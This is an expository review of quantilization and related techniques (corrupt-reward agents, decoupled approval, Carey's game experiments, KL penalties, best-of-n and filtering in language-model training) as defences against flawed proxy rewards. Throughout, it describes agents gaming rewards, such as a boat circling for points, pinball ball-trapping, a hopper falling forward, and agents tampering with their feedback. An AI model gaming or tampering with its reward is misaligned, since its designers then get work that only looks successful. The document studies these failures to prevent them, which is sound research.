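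It remains to choose δ. A high threshold selects better states but leaves a shorter list, so each corrupt state on it is more likely to be the one chosen. Write *p* for *m*/|S|, the fraction of states that are corrupt, and *x* for 1 − δ. The guaranteed reward is then (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*/*x*), which multiplies out to 1 + *p* − *x* − *p*/*x*. This is highest when *x* = √*p*, where it equals (1 − √*p*)². So the best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*m*/|S|), and with it:

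average regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(*m*/|S|))²

| Corrupt states | Best threshold δ | States that reach it, at least | Bound on average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 3.2% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |

The top row is the paper's own example. About half of the 0.06 comes from accepting states that score 0.97 instead of 1, and the other half from a roughly 3 percent chance of picking a corrupt state. Under the same assumptions, the two Bayesian agents can have regret close to 1.

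The bound gets worse quickly because it depends on the square root of the number of corrupt states. Ten times as many corrupt states make the bound about three times as large, and when a quarter of the states are corrupt, the guarantee is of little use. Designers also have to know roughly how many states are corrupt to set the threshold.

### Counting states instead of trusting people

The proof contains a special case of Taylor's cost guarantee. A state picked uniformly at random is corrupt with probability at most *m*/|S|. Quantilizing makes each state on the list |S|/|S_δ| times as likely, so the bound rises to *m*/|S_δ|. The assumption that good states are plentiful is new, and it turns a limit on harm into a guarantee of true reward.

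Safety also comes from a different source. Taylor needed a base distribution that rarely produces harmful actions, and human behaviour was the obvious candidate. Everitt and colleagues had no human data, and nobody would trust an agent that went to a random state. Their agent is safe only if the good states on its list greatly outnumber the corrupt ones.

This saves designers from having to model what people do, but the number of states depends on how someone describes the world. If the robot's sensors distinguish a thousand positions in the shower, there are a thousand corrupt states instead of one, and the robot is much more likely to end up in one. A base distribution taken from human behaviour avoids this problem, because splitting the shower into a thousand positions divides its probability among them without changing the total.

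The model also leaves out catastrophes. The worst state is worth 0 and the agent can always leave it, whereas the hidden cost in Taylor's theorem can be arbitrarily large. The 2017 agent has to visit every state before it begins to quantilize, so in a world with irreversible disasters, it would run into them while exploring.

### What the agent randomizes over

Ordinary reinforcement-learning agents already act at random some of the time. An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action it considers best and occasionally takes a random one. A *softmax* agent chooses among all its actions, giving higher probabilities to those with higher estimated value. Everitt and colleagues built a small environment to show that neither kind of randomness offers the same protection as quantilization.

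The world has a sound state, where the observed and true rewards are both just under 1, and a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. Suppose one of the agent's 100 actions leads to the sound state and the other 99 lead to the corrupt one. Both agents value the 99 actions slightly more highly, and even a random action nearly always leads to the corrupt state, so the agents spend almost all their time there and have a regret of nearly 1. A quantilizing agent with a threshold of 0.5 lists both states and picks each with probability one half, so its expected regret is just under 0.5.

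The quantilizing agent does better in this example because it randomizes over states, so the example gives only limited support for a cut-off. A softmax choice between the two *states* would also pick each about half the time, because their scores are nearly equal. A quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the 100 *actions* would nearly always end up in the corrupt state.

### When the agent has to keep moving

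Most tasks don't let an agent collect reward by standing still, so Everitt and colleagues also defined a more general agent that chooses among policies. Picking at random from the high-scoring policies would not work, because thousands of them may be different ways to reach and leave a single corrupt state, all earning the same false reward.

They wanted the candidate policies to get their rewards from different states. A state's contribution to a policy is the fraction of time the policy spends there times the state's observed reward. A set of states *supports* a policy at level δ if each state in it contributes at least δ divided by the size of the set. In the paper's illustration, a policy cycles through four states, two of which give a reward of 1. Each of those two contributes a quarter, so together they support the policy at δ = 0.5.

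The general agent works as follows:

1. It estimates the value of every fixed policy, and how much each state contributes to it.
2. It finds sets of states that don't overlap, each supporting a policy at level δ, and makes their combined size as large as possible.
3. It picks one state at random from all these sets.
4. It follows the policy which that state's set supports.

Because the sets don't overlap, each corrupt state can count against only one policy. A policy that earns its reward in many states is more likely to be chosen, and it would take very bad luck for all those states to be corrupt. The regret bound is again 1 − δ(1 − *m*/|S_δ|), where |S_δ| is now the total number of states in the sets.

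The bound on regret is often weak, because δ cannot exceed the average observed reward of the policies. In the loop that average is 0.5, so the bound cannot fall below 0.5. The bound is weak partly because the proof allows for a best policy that earns a reward of 1 per step, even where travelling makes that impossible.

The paper calls this definition "unsuitable for practical implementation" because of the data, memory and computation it would need. For example, a grid of 25 squares with five possible moves on each has 5²⁵ policies, or about 300 quadrillion, that always make the same move from a given square. The paper leaves a practical approximation to future research.

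They did speculate about how such an agent might behave. The boat gained only about 20 percent by circling, so a quantilizer could give up about that much observed reward and choose among many winning routes. An agent that could hijack its own reward channel might have to give up much more, because hijacking could yield far more reward than any legitimate behavior. Quantilization would still help if hijacking took a rare and deliberate sequence of actions.

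### The gridworld test

Everitt and colleagues tested the simple agent, which picks a state and stays there, on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. The agent could move in four directions or stay put.

The experiments compared quantilizing agents with *Q-learning*, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. One version of Q-learning acted at random 10 percent of the time, and another chose actions by softmax. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

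The table gives the average true reward per step. The last row is the calculated average for an agent that follows the definition and chooses with equal probability between the corrupt tile and the goal tiles.

| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.0085 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
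| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |
| Equal chance for each tile | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile, and got an observed reward of about 0.92 but almost no true reward. With four goal tiles, the quantilizers got nearly the same observed reward as Q-learning and at least 70 times its true reward.

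The runs behind these averages differ widely. A quantilizing agent chooses a tile once and stays there, so it gets either 0.9 per step or nothing. With four goal tiles, about one run in five should end permanently on the corrupt tile. The standard deviations are so large for this reason, at 0.32 to 0.39 for an average of about 0.7.

The results with one goal tile are puzzling. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile score above 0.1, so thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 all admit the same two tiles, and the average true reward should be about 0.45 for each threshold. A result of 0.378 could be chance in 100 runs, but 0.133 and 0.049 could not. With δ = 0.8, the bound derived above guarantees at least 0.8 × ½ = 0.4, about eight times the 0.049 the agent got.

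Everitt and colleagues don't explain this in either version of the paper. Perhaps their program applied the threshold to something other than a tile's reward, such as an estimate of long-run value. They published their code, so someone could check. In the long version, they note only that the best threshold varies with the number of goal tiles. In the short version, they leave out the results for one and two goal tiles and write that different thresholds "give similar results", which is true only of the grid with four goal tiles.

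So the experiment supports the general claim that a quantilizer does better when good tiles outnumber corrupt ones, but it is poor evidence about how to set the threshold. The grid doesn't satisfy the assumption of plentiful good states either, because at least 20 of its 25 tiles give a reward of only 0.1 or zero. δ = 0.8 came from the formula for the best threshold, but its guarantee doesn't apply to this grid.

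### What the authors did next

The short version calls the quantilizing agent "a promising modification of a traditional RL agent". The long version lists open questions, including how to build an efficient quantilizing agent and how to adjust the threshold as the agent learns. Another is whether quantilization could be combined with decoupled feedback that falls slightly short of the conditions for a full solution.

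Three of the authors, Everitt, Hutter and Krakovna, soon returned to false rewards. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter et al., 2019) is about agents that interfere with the process producing their reward, for example by rewriting the program that computes it. It cites the 2017 paper for the corrupt reward model and for decoupled feedback, but it doesn't mention quantilization or cite Taylor.

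Its solutions change what the agent optimizes. In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. If it also plans as though its goal will stay the same, it gains nothing by switching to a more generous reward function later. The aim was to find principles that hold however capable the agent becomes. This may be why quantilization no longer appears, since a quantilizer would still rank tampering highly and only choose it less often.

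These designs don't solve the boat's problem, however, because the boat didn't change its reward function. The 2019 paper explicitly leaves open how to specify a good reward function.

Decoupled feedback had a more direct successor in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), by Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, including Krakovna, Everitt and Legg. They cite the 2017 no-free-lunch theorem as the reason for restricting the kinds of corruption they consider. In their main case, tampering adds the same amount to all the feedback an agent receives in a given state, whatever the agent asks about.

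Suppose an agent can press a button that adds 10 points to its feedback. An ordinary agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken, so pressing the button appears to be worth 10 points more than it is. The decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. If it presses the button, the extra 10 points go to whichever action it asked about, so on average they don't favour pressing the button. Uesato and colleagues proved that, for one of their two algorithms, the average change to the policy is the same as it would be without tampering.

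They tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D environment based on the corrupt reward model, in which agents can physically interfere with their feedback. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled agents avoided it and still did their task well. *REALab*'s designers believe it covers only a small range of the ways an agent could tamper in the real world.

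## 2019: when the guarantee holds, and the first tests with human demonstrations

Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a grid, where the agent had no human behaviour to start from. In 2019, Ryan Carey of Oxford University ran the first tests with human demonstrations, using recordings of people playing three simple games. He also worked out what happens to Taylor's guarantee when the proxy reward can be wrong in ways that her proof excludes.

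Carey's paper carries the header of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but it was a workshop paper, listed among the *Accepted papers* of a workshop there on safe machine learning. Only five of the workshop's 35 papers were about long-term safety or value alignment, according to *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* by Krakovna (2019), who co-wrote the 2017 paper and helped organize the workshop. Later that month, a seminar in Cambridge University's engineering department discussed Carey's paper.

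### Instructions and demonstrations

Carey split the true reward into two parts:

true reward = proxy reward + implicit reward

The *implicit reward* of an action is whatever the proxy reward leaves out. It is negative if the proxy reward is too high and positive if it is too low. The agent has access to the proxy reward but not the implicit reward.

No policy could guarantee a good result if the implicit reward could be anything, so Carey assumed that it averages at least −*k* under the base distribution, in his case human demonstrations. He reasoned that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but should then show it in the demonstrations. For example, a driving instructor might tell a pupil to reach the station quickly and not mention red lights. If the instructor nearly always stops at them, *k* is small, and a pupil who copies the instructor will stop too.

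In a *robust reward problem*, the agent must choose the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward. A policy's guaranteed true reward is the lowest true reward it could get under any implicit reward that meets this condition. The best policy depends on how far the implicit reward can go in each direction.

### Proxies that are only ever too high

Taylor's guarantee applies when the implicit reward is never above zero, so there may be hidden harms but no hidden benefits. A courier company that measures its drivers by parcels delivered is roughly in this position, because the count leaves out crushed boxes and dangerous driving but little that is good. If the company trains new drivers to work like a driver picked at random from the fastest tenth, it can expect at most ten times the usual damage.

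Carey extended the theorem slightly, to proxies that can also be too low by up to *b* points. The amount by which an action's implicit reward falls short of *b* is never negative, and it averages at most *k* + *b* under the base distribution. Quantilizing multiplies that average by at most 1/q, so the quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least:

*b* − (*k* + *b*)/q = −*k*/q − *b*(1 − q)/q

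With *k* = 1 and q = 0.1, the guarantee is 10 points below the quantilizer's average proxy reward if *b* = 0, and 19 points below it if *b* = 1. The extra 9 points arise because every action in the nine-tenths of behaviour that the quantilizer drops could have a hidden benefit of one point. The remaining actions could then be 9 points worse without pulling the overall average below −1. A quantilizer with a suitable q still has the best guarantee of any policy.

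Carey used the same theory to criticize methods that add an optimization score to an imitation score and take the single action with the highest total. In a continuous range of actions, such as the angles of a steering wheel, every exact angle has a base probability of zero, so a rule that always picks one angle has no limit on its hidden cost. This criticism applies only to rules that settle on one action, because a policy that spreads its choices over a range can keep its density ratios finite.

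### Limited losses and unlimited benefits

Now suppose that hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits aren't, as when someone picks library books by their average rating. A bad choice wastes an evening at most, but a poorly rated book might become a lifelong favourite.

Carey found that the best guarantee here comes either from taking the highest-scoring action or from pure imitation. A quantilizer never takes actions below its cut-off, but only those actions might have hidden benefits. Those benefits could be large enough to keep the demonstrators' average above −*k* even if every action above the cut-off has the largest possible hidden loss. The quantilizer would then incur that loss. A maximizer risks the same loss but gets a higher proxy reward.

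For example, suppose the highest proxy reward is 100, the top tenth of actions average 95, the base distribution averages 50, and *k* is 5. The table gives the true reward each policy can guarantee.

| Largest hidden loss | Maximizer | 0.1-quantilizer | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 75 | 45 |
| 200 | −100 | −105 | 45 |

The paper's theorem is too strong. It puts every policy's guarantee at or below both the maximizer's and the imitator's, but in the first row of the table the maximizer can guarantee more than the imitator. Carey's proof shows only that no policy can guarantee more than the larger of the two, which is enough for his conclusion about quantilizers.

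### No limit in either direction

If hidden losses and hidden benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A parent who judges a childhood by exam results is in a similar position. An extra hour of study may do harm, and the hour of play it replaces might have done good, without either showing in the results. Nobody can put a limit on the harm or the good, so the cautious choice is to raise the child as trusted parents do.

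The proof works for any departure from the demonstrations, however small. Suppose people choose each of two actions half the time, and a policy chooses the first one 51 percent of the time. The first action might have a hidden loss of a million points and the second a hidden benefit of a million. People would then break even on average, but the policy would lose 20,000 points. The policy's average loss has no upper limit, because the two hidden amounts could be arbitrarily large.

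This standard is very demanding because it counts against every attempt to improve on the demonstrators. It also formalizes Taylor's worry about butterfly effects.

### Which case describes real tasks?

In *When to use quantilization*, a forum post from early 2019, Carey called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far. He thought it had received little attention partly because researchers weren't clear what formal problem it solved that other algorithms didn't. He set out the robust reward problem to answer that, then considered which of the three cases real tasks resemble.

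Carey put fully general, autonomous tasks in the last case, because an AI's actions could have enormous consequences, good or bad, far into the future. Imitation would then be the only safe choice in theory. He suggested working on systems that imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulations, but noted that these would basically think faster than people, not better.

He was undecided about narrower tasks. For Taylor's assumption to fit, people have to put everything important into either the proxy reward or the demonstrations, and the system must not make large, unseen benefits rarer. If designers notice that the system has stopped producing some benefit, they can switch it off and correct the proxy, but they can't do that for benefits they don't know about.

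Even if the assumption holds, quantilizing isn't always better than imitation. If *k* = 1, going from imitation to *q* = 0.5 raises the worst-case loss from 1 point to 2, so the better half of the demonstrations has to beat the average by more than 1 point to make up for this. At *q* = 0.1 the worst-case loss is 10 points, and the top tenth has to beat the average by more than 9. Carey concluded that imitation will be best for many proxy rewards, and that quantilization is best only if some fairly common actions are much better than average.

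A commenter on the post asked whether this amounted to pass/fail grading. The commenter's example was paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which encourages them to teach to the test. With a fixed passing score, good teachers could pass without doing this, though bad teachers would still try it. Carey replied that quantilization is more like hiring a teacher at random from those above a performance threshold. He added that if all the teachers exploit the test as far as they can, there may be no limit on how much of their measured performance is counterfeit.

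The reply points out that a quantilizer's guarantee requires a base distribution that stays the same when someone starts selecting from it. Recordings of past behaviour satisfy this requirement, but people may change their behaviour if they know how an employer will judge them.

### When high scores require harm

Carey's three cases concern how large the proxy's errors can be and in which direction, but it also matters where the errors fall in the ranking. An earlier forum analysis considered a proxy on which the only way to score highly is to do something harmful. A quantilizer may then be no safer than a maximizer, as in the version of the trading example where the top 100 plans were all harmful.

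Quantilization can also fail with a better proxy if q is badly chosen. If q is too large, the agent mostly picks mediocre actions, and if it is too small, all the remaining actions may be harmful. An alternative from the same analysis is to choose among actions that score within some percentage of the best, instead of taking a fixed fraction of the base distribution. This makes mediocre choices less likely but harmful ones more likely.

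It also suggested changing the task so that safe ways to score well certainly exist. For example, designers could ask a system to make one paperclip, give it no credit for more, and leave simple tools for melting and stretching steel within reach. People can be fairly confident that these tools are enough to make a paperclip safely, and there are then probably many similar safe plans with high scores. A quantilizer has a good chance of picking one of them.

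### Three games with the wrong reward

Carey wrote at the end of the forum post that the question now mainly needed experiments, and his workshop paper reports some. He changed the reward in each of three standard test environments so that an agent could score well without doing what the designers wanted.

| Game | Human recordings | Proxy reward | True reward | What the maximizing agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
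| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Minus one point per step, so faster is better | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Time before the episode ends plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | Trapped the ball between the bumpers |

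The car in Mountain Car sits between two hills and has to reach a flag on the right. The hopper is a simulated one-legged robot with three joints. Pinball is an old Atari game. In a known trick, the player traps the ball between the two upper-right bumpers and nudges the table to keep it there, so that it keeps scoring.

Each maximizing agent pursued the proxy reward with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm: SARSA for the car, PPO for the hopper and Rainbow for pinball. Carey chose SARSA because a more complex learner got stuck on Mountain Car even when it was trained on the true reward. This choice rules out a weak algorithm as the reason the car stayed on the hill.

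Carey and a student volunteer made the Hopper recordings in around four hours, using six keys to push the joints back and forth. Their individual counts add up to 3,735, a hundred fewer than the stated total. The recordings must have averaged under four seconds each, so most attempts probably ended in a quick fall. The pinball recordings came from an existing collection of human play.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked whole recordings by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network on these to predict what the player did at each moment, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The imitator was the same network trained on all the recordings, which makes it a 1-quantilizer. Because Carey ranked whole recordings, the factor 1/q should apply once to the entire game rather than multiplying at every step.

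### What the quantilizers achieved

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three games. The maximizers earned high proxy rewards, as intended, but low true rewards.

The quantilizers did less well against the imitator. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but those with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

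Carey's abstract nevertheless claims that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". This is true of the maximizing agents but not of imitation, the harder baseline. In two of the games, the imitation agent, which ignored the proxy reward, did better than the quantilizers. The body of the paper describes the results accurately, but Krakovna's report on the workshop repeats the stronger claim, crediting the quantilizing agent with beating both imitation and ordinary reinforcement learning in every environment.

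Quantilization did best in Hopper, where it has no guarantee, although Carey expected it to do best in Video Pinball. Only Video Pinball meets Taylor's condition, because the penalty for the bumper trick can lower the true reward but never raise it.

Hopper illustrates the mild form of Goodhart's law. Human recordings with more forward lean tended to earn more true reward, so selecting for lean also selected for better hopping. The link failed only for the PPO agent, which leaned so far that it fell. If most of the recordings were poor, they also left plenty of room for improvement.

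The other two games seem to have gone wrong for different reasons. In Mountain Car, proxy reward rose as q fell, so the selection worked as intended but did not produce faster driving. Perhaps players who lingered on the right-hand slope collected more proxy reward than those who went straight to the flag. In Video Pinball, Carey found no clear relationship between q and proxy reward, although a smaller q should raise it. The networks apparently failed to reproduce the better play in the recordings they learned from, so this game provides little evidence about whether Taylor's theorem is useful in practice.

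The pinball comparison also depends on how heavily the designers penalize the bumper trick. If the penalty were small enough, the agent that traps the ball would have the highest true reward as well as the highest score.

### From the definition to a trained network

Carey named two sources of error that the theorems leave out. The first is that his agents had only samples from the base distribution and not the distribution itself. A small q makes this worse, because few recordings remain:

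| q | Mountain Car | Hopper | Video Pinball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 1,918 | 190 |
| 0.25 | 225 | 959 | 95 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 384 | 38 |
| 0.01 | 9 | 38 | 4 |

A network can't learn much about pinball from four games, and luck largely determines which four score highest. Small samples also make *k* look too low, since 380 recordings probably won't include something terrible that people do once in 10,000 games.

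The second error is that the trained network only approximates the quantilizer's distribution. It may predict a player's action wrongly and reach a position that no player reached, where it has no examples to copy. Such mistakes can push density ratios above the cap that Taylor's bound depends on.

This can easily happen, as it did with the Hopper agent. The players could push each joint forward, backward or not at all, but the agent applied the average of the pushes that its network predicted. If the network predicted an even split between forward and no push, the agent pushed forward at half strength. Such an action has a base probability of zero, so the guarantee would not have covered it even if Hopper had met Taylor's condition. The paper's most successful quantilizer was therefore useful for imitating good recordings, but it was not a quantilizer in the strict sense.

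The theory also gave Carey little help in choosing q. He describes a range of 0.125 to 0.5 in his methods but also reports results for 0.1 and 0.01. Only 0.01 clearly beat imitation. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, a later forum post, argues that the cost bound is generally a poor guide to choosing q, because designers know neither the hidden costs nor how much cost is too much. It proposes deriving the best policy from the system's uncertainty about the true goal and a measure of how reliable that uncertainty is, and the resulting policy is often still a quantilizer.

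### A similar idea in robot planning

Carey also credited Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) with rediscovering quantilization independently. *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* describes a simulated robot arm that learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. The proxy reward is the reward that the arm's model predicts, and the true reward is what the arm earns when it carries out the plan.

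A planner that searches for the highest predicted reward tends to find plans for which the prediction is wrong. When the arm had to push an object to a target, planners using simpler models found plans in which the object moved without being touched or the arm passed through it. These plans used jerky movements, while the training data consisted of smooth, random ones.

Mishra and colleagues therefore trained a second network on the sequences of movements in the data. It turns a code of eight numbers into ten steps of movement that resemble the training data. The planner searches over these codes instead of individual movements, so it mostly evaluates plans similar to those in the data. In 100 trials of each task, this method earned the most true reward and had the smallest gap between predicted and true reward.

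The diagnosis is the same as Taylor's, but it is too strong to say that the remedy rediscovers quantilization. The planner takes the best plan it can find rather than sampling from a top fraction, and nothing stops it from always choosing a plan that was extremely rare in the data. It most resembles a quantilizer with q close to 0.

Mishra and colleagues don't cite Taylor. They kept their planner near its training data because its plans failed when it strayed. Researchers could evidently arrive at this kind of restraint without knowing about quantilization.

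## 2017–2026: how KL penalties, best-of-n and filtering entered language-model training

Language-model developers use three methods that resemble quantilization. They penalize KL divergence from a starting model, they draw several answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward (best-of-n sampling), or they train a model on only the highest-scoring answers (filtering). The KL penalty has the best-documented history, which starts before Taylor's paper.

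### A neural network that writes tunes

In *KL control*, an agent maximizes its reward minus a penalty for moving away from a prior policy, which serves as the base distribution. The technique comes from the mathematics of controlling partly random systems and dates back at least to a 2007 paper by Emanuel Todorov. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to neural networks that generate sequences. The paper appeared in 2017 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

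Earlier researchers had used other priors. One method limited each update by keeping the agent close to its policy from the previous round of training. *Trust-region methods*, which John Schulman and others introduced to reinforcement learning in 2015, rest on a similar idea. Jaques and colleagues instead started with a network already trained on data and used a frozen copy of it as the prior. The penalty applied to the new network's total distance from that copy, however small the individual updates were.

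Jaques and colleagues first trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. The melodies it generated wandered, and 63 percent of their notes were in passages that repeated one note excessively. The researchers then turned some textbook rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating notes, into a reward, and trained a second network on that reward with a KL penalty. The excessive repetition almost disappeared, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. Under a frozen copy of the first network, its notes were about as likely as random picks from the 38 options.

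Jaques and colleagues had partly the same reasons for the penalty as Taylor. They warned that "the hand-crafted rewards cannot be fully trusted", and they knew their rules of melody were incomplete. But they didn't fully trust the data either, since it can contain biases, so they wanted to use each to correct the other. They also liked the penalty because it keeps the output varied. They were not trying to prevent catastrophes, and they did not prove a bound on harm.

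The second experiment by Jaques and colleagues shows how a KL penalty can fall short. They trained a network to write the chemical formulas of drug-like molecules, but it learned to score well with trivial molecules or long carbon chains. Even after they added penalties for both, the network still tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because carbon was very common in its original training data. A penalty for leaving the base distribution does little to prevent exploits that are already likely under that distribution, and Taylor's guarantee has the same weakness.

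### From melodies to chatbots

OpenAI took the penalty from this work. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote that they were following Jaques and her co-authors. They trained GPT-2, a language model of the time, to continue passages of fiction in a happier or more descriptive style, and to summarize articles. The reward model learned from people's choices among four texts at a time, and the language model trained on this reward:

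reward = reward model's score − β · ln[π(answer) / γ(answer)]

Here π is the model in training, γ is the base distribution, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the subtracted term over the model's answers is β times the KL divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it stops the model from moving too far from the texts on which the reward model is valid. In the fiction tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. When the researchers removed the penalty in a test with an automatic sentiment score, the model wrote strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

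The penalty still let the model move a long way from the original model. During training, β was adjusted to reach a KL divergence of 6 nats for descriptive text and 10 nats for happy text. A log density ratio of 10 corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000.

A programming mistake showed that a KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent without keeping its content acceptable. The mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the model was trained to seek the worst possible score while still writing natural language. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and while the researchers slept, the model soon learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt.

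The summarization model learned to copy whole sentences from the article, and labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' shortcut, which a KL penalty cannot correct.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the labelling and used larger models to summarize Reddit posts. They set β at 0.05 in their main runs, so the KL penalty took about 0.35 points of reward from a summary that was 1,000 times more likely than under the base distribution. On the reward model's scale, a lead of 0.35 points means odds of about 1.4 to 1 that a labeller will prefer the summary. A modest predicted advantage could therefore offset the penalty for a very large density ratio.

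OpenAI then applied the method to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of the GPT-3 language model trained on the judgements of about 40 contractors. Labellers preferred its answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time. Despite the KL penalty, scores fell on some public language tests, and OpenAI mixed some of the original training text back in to recover them.

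The stated purpose of the penalty changed over these years:

| Work | Base distribution | Reasons for staying close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues | A network trained on songs or molecules | Keep what the network learned from data, keep the output varied, and rely less on an imperfect reward |
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, further trained on books for the fiction tasks | Keep the output varied and coherent, and stay where the reward model is valid |
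| Stiennon and colleagues | A model trained to imitate Reddit summaries | Keep the output varied, and avoid summaries unlike those the reward model has seen |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | GPT-3 trained on contractors' demonstrations | Reduce overoptimization of the reward model |

By 2022, OpenAI was giving as its only reason for the penalty the problem that quantilization was designed to address.

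### What the reference lists contain

None of the four works in the table cites Taylor. She may still have influenced them, since researchers also pick up ideas from conversations and forum posts and may forget the source. OpenAI's researchers certainly knew some of MIRI's work, because the InstructGPT paper cites *Corrigibility*, which MIRI researchers presented at an AAAI workshop in 2015, a year before Taylor presented her quantilization paper at the same conference. It also cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But it mentions *Corrigibility* only as an example of theoretical alignment research, in a passage that calls such research "rather abstract" and contrasts InstructGPT with it.

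OpenAI credits the KL penalty to Jaques and her co-authors, who credit KL control. Todorov's paper on KL control came out nine years before Taylor's on quantilization. These documented sources are enough to explain where the penalty came from without quantilization. If Taylor's work had any effect here, it could only have been on why OpenAI found the penalty attractive.

Even that motive may have come from OpenAI's own work. Dario Amodei co-wrote OpenAI's 2016 post about the circling boat and is also an author of the 2019 and 2020 papers. OpenAI had its own examples of untrustworthy rewards and did not need MIRI to point out the problem. The overlap with Taylor is best described as a shared motive.

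### Best-of-n as a measuring instrument

Best-of-n sampling entered this line of work when Stiennon and colleagues used it to test whether their reward model was a better guide to quality than ROUGE, a standard score that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. They drew up to 2,048 summaries of a post from the same model, kept each measure's top-ranked summary, and asked people to judge the results. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries at a smaller n, and at a much lower quality, than selecting by the reward model.

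"Learning to summarize from human feedback" (2020) called best-of-n an inefficient way to optimize, but used it because it is simple and depends only on the order of the scores. If someone doubles every score or takes its logarithm, best-of-n still picks the same summary. This allowed a fair comparison between optimizing for ROUGE and optimizing for a reward model, which use different scales. Quantilization also depends only on the ranking, whereas under a KL penalty, doubling the reward has the same effect as halving β.

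People judged summaries from best-of-n and from reinforcement learning to be about equally good when the summaries had the same average proxy reward. The reinforcement-learning model reached that reward at a larger KL divergence from the base distribution.

A year later, OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) produced its best answers with best-of-n. OpenAI recorded people researching questions in a text-based web browser and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The trained model then wrote several answers to each question, and OpenAI used the one that a reward model scored highest. People preferred these answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56 percent of the time, and to the most popular answer on Reddit 69 percent of the time.

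The method Nakano and colleagues used resembles Taylor's suggestion of sampling from a model of human behaviour, except that they took the top answer, while a quantilizer would pick at random from the top few. They wanted better answers, and their base distribution was human because the model needed demonstrations to learn to browse at all.

### Training on the top fraction

Selecting an answer at response time takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write many answers for each one it delivers. Developers can avoid this by filtering answers once and training the model on the ones they keep. Of the three methods, filtering is the closest to a quantilizer, and Carey's 2019 game-playing agents worked this way.

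*Decision Transformer* (2021) contains almost the same procedure under the name *percentile behaviour cloning*. The network imitates the top X percent of recorded time steps, ranked by the total reward of the game they came from. The paper tests 10, 25, 40 and 100 percent, and notes the same trade-off between the quality and number of examples that Carey faced.

The paper presents percentile cloning as a new method, two years after Carey's experiments. This suggests that the researchers arrived at it independently, which would not be surprising for such a simple idea. They also used it for a different purpose, to check whether their network, which generates actions to match a requested total reward, was merely imitating the better games. In most of the games, the network did better than every version of percentile cloning.

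"Decision Transformer: Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling" calls percentile cloning, which imitates only the top X% of the data ranked by return, "not a realistic approach", because finding the best X requires trying several values and seeing how well the resulting agents play. Choosing q, the top fraction of actions from which a quantilizer samples, is harder still. Trial runs with a proxy reward measure only that reward, so they cannot show when q has become too small.

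*Quark* (2022) brought selection by quantile to language models, with the aim of making them unlearn unwanted behaviour such as toxic language. It works as follows:

1. The original model writes answers to a set of prompts. A reward function scores each answer, and the answers go into a pool.
2. The developers sort the pool by score into K groups of equal size and give each group a label. In the paper's illustration, "how are you?" goes into the top group and an insult into the bottom one.
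3. They train the model to produce answers like those in each group when it sees that group's label in front of the prompt.
4. The model writes new answers with the top label in front of every prompt. These also receive scores and go into the pool.
5. The developers repeat steps 2 to 4. When the model is in use, every prompt carries the top label.

For a single prompt, if the model learns each group perfectly, the top label makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/K after the first round, where K is the number of groups. With five groups, it samples from the best fifth of what the original model would have written.

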